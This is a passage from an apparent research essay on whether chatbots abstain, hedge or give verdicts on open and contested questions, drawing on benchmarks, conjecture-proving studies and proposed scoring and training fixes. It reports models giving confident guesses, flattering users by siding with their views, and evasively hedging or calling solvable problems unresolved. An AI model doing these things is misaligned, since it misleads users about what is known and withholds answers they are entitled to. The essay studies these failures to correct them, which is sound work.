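Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test in *AbstentionBench*. They gave 20 language models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. These questions either had no known answer, left out necessary details, contained a false premise or depended on personal opinion. The main measure was the share of them on which a model abstained, meaning it avoided a direct answer, for instance by expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing.

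Models did well on questions with unknown answers, with almost perfect results on the Known Unknowns set. They did poorly on every other type of question. On a set of medical questions that lacked necessary details, they almost never abstained. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

To find out which stage of training was responsible, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage. The first stage teaches the model to follow instructions using example answers. The second trains it on preferences between pairs of answers, and the third rewards it for answers that a program verifies as correct, mainly in mathematics.

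If approval discouraged admissions of ignorance, abstention should have fallen in the preference stage, which came second. On most types of question, it tended to rise through the first two stages, then fell after training on verified answers. The main exception was questions with missing details, where abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

This counts against the simple form of the first prediction. But the preferences came from an open research dataset, not from users rating answers to their own questions. Abstention was also defined so broadly that a chatbot could have counted as abstaining even after it switched from saying "nobody knows" to giving a verdict with a caveat. Plain admissions might therefore have become rarer without lowering the score.

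The fall after training on verified answers suggests a different cause of overconfidence. A program that checks answers gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the guessing carries over to questions that have no answer.

They found a similar pattern in two models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, which abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that models show signs of recognising an unanswerable question while reasoning but often fail to abstain at the end.

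Those models are now old, and newer ones can also solve some questions that were open when asked. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) had GPT models attempt 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. On each attempt, the models could give a proof, a counterexample or a verdict of "unresolved". Stronger versions then retried the unresolved conjectures.

| Attempt | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Still unresolved |
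|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

A second copy of the same model reviewed each of the 125 claimed solutions, and 84% passed. For the 95 conjectures without a passing solution, the models reported that they had not solved 75 and claimed solutions that failed review for about 20. That is a fairly good record for systems instructed to make a sustained attempt. But the instructions for the first attempt listed "unresolved" as a permitted verdict, which an ordinary user's question does not, and no experts checked the results.

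The study also shows a problem with treating abstention as the right answer to an open question. If a chatbot proves a conjecture, it should say so, but it would lose marks for this on a test that labelled the conjecture unanswerable.

In a newer comparison, Şenol and colleagues put 3,000 questions to 14 finished models. The questions covered invented names, events after the training data end, very obscure facts and details missing from a document. Overall scores, which combined restraint, avoidance of unhedged false answers and calibration, ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Nearly all the models were excellent at finding information that a document did contain, so ability does not explain the range. Differences in training might, but the study did not separate the effect of ratings from the effects of anything else developers do.

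Together, these results are better evidence that graded tests cause missing admissions of uncertainty than that approval does. They leave open what happens on obscure unresolved questions when ordinary users give the rewards.

### Does the verdict follow the user?

Recent evidence from mathematics is reassuring. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that asks models to prove plausible but false statements, many of them conjectures that researchers have refuted. Asking for a proof implies that the statement is true, so a model inclined to please would supply a bogus proof. The instructions for writing new problems describe models as now "incredibly good" at refuting such statements, and therefore limit the search to claims that were essentially open until recently.

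In mathematics, a model can find that a user's statement is false, which can stop it from agreeing. On a contested question, there is a competent case on both sides, so the model can agree with the user without making an obvious error.

The evidence from AI models favours the prediction. Cheng and colleagues found that models often sided with the writer in Reddit disputes where the community had not. Fein and colleagues found that reward models often preferred a wrong answer when the user had suggested it.

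Neither study shows that ratings caused chatbots to take sides on questions that divide experts. Kirichenko and colleagues included questions whose answers depend on opinion, and models often answered them too definitely, but they did not vary what the user believed. A better test would put the same contested question to a chatbot three times, with the user leaning one way, leaning the other way and expressing no view. Running this test before and after training on user ratings would show whether the training made the chatbot's verdict more likely to change with the user's view.

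### Do implicit hedges last longer?

This prediction is largely untested. Kirichenko and colleagues counted statements of ignorance and answers with caveats together. Şenol and colleagues classified abstentions and hedged answers separately, but their restraint score combines them, and they tested finished models rather than successive stages of training.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, studied how well chatbots' hedges match their accuracy. They trained a small model on people's judgements to convert phrases such as "probably" into confidence scores, then compared those scores with how often each chatbot was right. Most models, including GPT-5, did poorly with an ordinary question. On a hard trivia test, a simple instruction to hedge when unsure reduced GPT-5 mini's calibration error from 48 to 34 percentage points and Qwen3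 235B's from 30 to 19, but gpt-oss-120b's only from 66 to 63.

At least some chatbots can therefore express more of their doubt than they normally do. Training on approval might have suppressed this expression, but the models might equally never have learned to express doubt without being asked. To find out which happened, researchers would need to count explicit and implicit hedges in answers to the same unresolved questions at each stage of training.

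If the prediction is right, the total number of hedges would be a poor measure of a chatbot's honesty. A chatbot could stop saying "nobody knows" but keep saying "most likely", and Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on answers hedged with "most likely" almost as much as on plain statements.

### Hedging where an answer exists

A chatbot that calls the Jacobian conjecture unsolved today is cautious but wrong. Evasive hedging withholds information from the user and is as much a failure of calibration as overconfidence.

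Approval ratings could also teach a chatbot to flatter users who reveal their opinions and to be evasive with those who don't. Suppose users raise their rating by 0.5 points when a verdict matches their opinion, lower it by 2 points when it doesn't, and lower it by 0.5 points for a noncommittal answer. If the chatbot can tell what the user thinks, it gets the highest rating by agreeing. If it can't, and users are evenly split, a verdict changes the rating by −0.75 points on average, so the noncommittal answer is better. A test that uses only neutrally worded questions would detect only the evasion.

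Kirichenko and colleagues found little sign of excessive caution. When models abstained, they were usually right to, and an instruction describing when to abstain made them do so more often with little loss of precision. But Şenol and colleagues cite earlier research in which RLHF-trained models both declined some questions they could have answered and confidently answered others that had no answer.

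The mathematics study shows how hard evasion can be to recognise. Later attempts produced candidate solutions to 43 of the 118 conjectures that the first model had called unresolved. The first model may have failed to find these solutions rather than evaded the problems, but an outside reader would have seen the same word, "unresolved", from a model that had barely tried.

Tests that include only unanswerable questions can't detect evasion. On the restraint measure used by Şenol and colleagues, a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100%. A useful test has to mix unresolved questions with settled ones that look similar.

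### Credit for abstaining

If tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing, developers can change the scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten influential tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for that answer. They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

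For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's confidence in its answer, is greater than t, so an honest model answers exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5, 3 points when t = 0.75, and 9 points when t = 0.9. The model doesn't have to state a probability, but repeating a question at several thresholds can show the range its confidence falls in. A model that answers at 0.75 and abstains at 0.9 behaves as if its confidence is between the two.

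*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple safeguard on 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The reported scores imply the following shares of right and wrong answers when the question did not specify how errors would be scored.

| Model | Right, normally | Wrong, normally | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
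|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, even though the instructions stated that penalty, so they would have done better by never answering.

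Training can use the same idea. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to training on verifiable answers. This type of training had reduced abstention in Tülu 3. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Both versions need someone to mark answers right or wrong, which is impossible for a verdict on P versus NP. A developer can instead mark the claim that nobody has settled the question, which is known to be true. This works for open questions if someone keeps a list of them up to date. It works less well for contested questions, where people may also disagree about whether the experts are divided. If abstaining always earns full credit on such questions, the chatbot also gains nothing by reporting which answer is more likely.

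Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores degrees of doubt. "Probably, but nobody has proved it" is often the best reply to an open question, and it fits none of these categories.

### Matching words to the model's own doubt

A different approach compares the confidence a model expresses with its internal confidence, instead of with whether its answers are correct. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call this faithful calibration in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They sample several answers to the same question and estimate the model's internal confidence from how much the answers agree. If seven out of ten samples agree with a claim, the model should express about 70% confidence in it.

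In training, the model attaches a confidence score to each sentence and earns a reward when the scores match its internal confidence. It also predicts how well they will match. Among answers whose scores match better than average, those with accurate predictions get up to twice as much weight. A separate model then turns the scores into hedges that suit the reader and the subject.

The researchers trained small models only on trivia questions and tested them on ten datasets. One was SelfAware, which Şenol and colleagues say pairs unanswerable questions, such as those without scientific consensus, with similar answerable ones.

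| Model | All ten datasets | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with special prompting | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5, with special prompting | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The improvement on SelfAware is the best evidence here that a remedy that works on questions with answers can also work on questions without them. The full reward included terms for correctness, which require an answer key, but only for the training questions.

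Annotators also preferred the resulting hedges to those from an earlier method, which tended to repeat the same phrases. They chose the new hedges at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability. This suggests that some dislike of hedging is due to clumsy phrasing, but it doesn't show that people would choose a hedged answer over a plain one, because both methods hedged.

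Faithful confidence can still be wrong, because a model that gives the same mistaken answer ten times will faithfully report that it is certain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that checks based on agreement can miss consistent systematic errors. Improving faithfulness also may not improve accuracy-based calibration. Training Llama with ordinary reinforcement learning gave a lower faithfulness score than the new method (0.77 against 0.84) but a better Brier score (0.20 against 0.26).

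Training on approval could also create the agreement that this method measures. Suppose a model initially answers "yes" to a contested question 60% of the time, and users rate "yes" 0.2 points higher than "no". At β = 0.1, training raises the share of "yes" answers to 92%. The model has learned nothing about the question, but its samples now nearly all agree, and a faithful chatbot would tell users that it was 92% sure.

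Developers might avoid this by measuring agreement in a copy of the model saved before approval training. Liu and colleagues started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so their measure would include any false agreement from earlier training on preferences.

### Questions that events will settle

Developers can check a chatbot's forecasts once the outcomes are known. For example, a chatbot can state a probability before an election, and the developer can compute its Brier score after the result. The chatbot can't improve its expected score by stating more confidence than it has, and the score doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

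The developer can have a model whose training data end in January forecast events from February to June and check the forecasts immediately, because the outcomes are already known. Şenol and colleagues assembled questions about events after each model's cutoff to see whether its answers would acknowledge that it lacked the information, and similar questions could test the probabilities it gives. The developer has to make sure that the model has no access to the outcomes through lookup tools or later training data.

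Mathematical conjectures can also test a model's calibration. A model with no information from after April 2026 could have estimated the chance that the unit-distance conjecture was true. Because the conjecture was false, an estimate of 95% would have received a Brier penalty of 0.90, and an estimate of 60% a penalty of 0.36. One result cannot show which estimate was more reasonable, but estimates for several hundred conjectures could show whether a model overestimates how likely conjectures are to be true. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, 56% of the claimed solutions were counterexamples.

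Some of those counterexamples refuted only the literal wording. One was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. A forecaster who correctly judged the intended conjecture would lose points for an oversight in the text, so a fair test needs careful wording and an expert to decide what counts as an answer.

The questions that get settled are also atypical. A conjecture that AI resolves within months is probably easier than P versus NP, and a chatbot can be well calibrated on the first kind of problem but not on the second. Forecasting elections is similarly limited as practice for moral or historical disputes, because forecasters have many past elections to learn from.

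Sometimes a chatbot can answer a question that people have not. *UQ* (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, screened models' answers automatically and then asked people to check those that passed. The best model passed the screening on 15% of questions, and the first human checks confirmed that some of its answers were correct. This kind of scoring works when people can recognise a good answer that they could not have found themselves, as they often can with a proof.

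### When no outcome ever arrives

The Brier score cannot be calculated without an outcome. Developers can still give credit for abstaining when the chatbot should say that a question is open, because they can check that claim against the current literature. But this credit does not train the chatbot in how strongly to lean towards one side. Training on forecasts may teach habits that carry over to unresolved questions, as training on trivia carried over to SelfAware, but developers could not use outcomes to confirm that the habits had carried over.

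Faithful calibration and consistency tests remain usable because they need only the model's own answers. A chatbot that gives a 70% chance that P differs from NP should give a 30% chance that they are equal, however the user words the question. Its verdict on a contested question should also not change with the user's opinion. Developers could penalise such changes directly in training without deciding which side is right.

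On some contested questions, developers can use expert opinion in place of a known outcome. If a survey finds that 80% of specialists favour one explanation, a developer can mark a chatbot down for describing the field as evenly split or unanimous. This rewards the chatbot for reporting expert opinion accurately, but it doesn't reward the correct answer if most experts are mistaken.

Nobody will survey experts about a quarrel between two friends, but a developer can still give a chatbot each friend's account in turn and penalise it for siding with whoever is asking. That would remove the flattery but wouldn't ensure good judgement, because a chatbot that always blamed the friend who had shouted would also pass the test.
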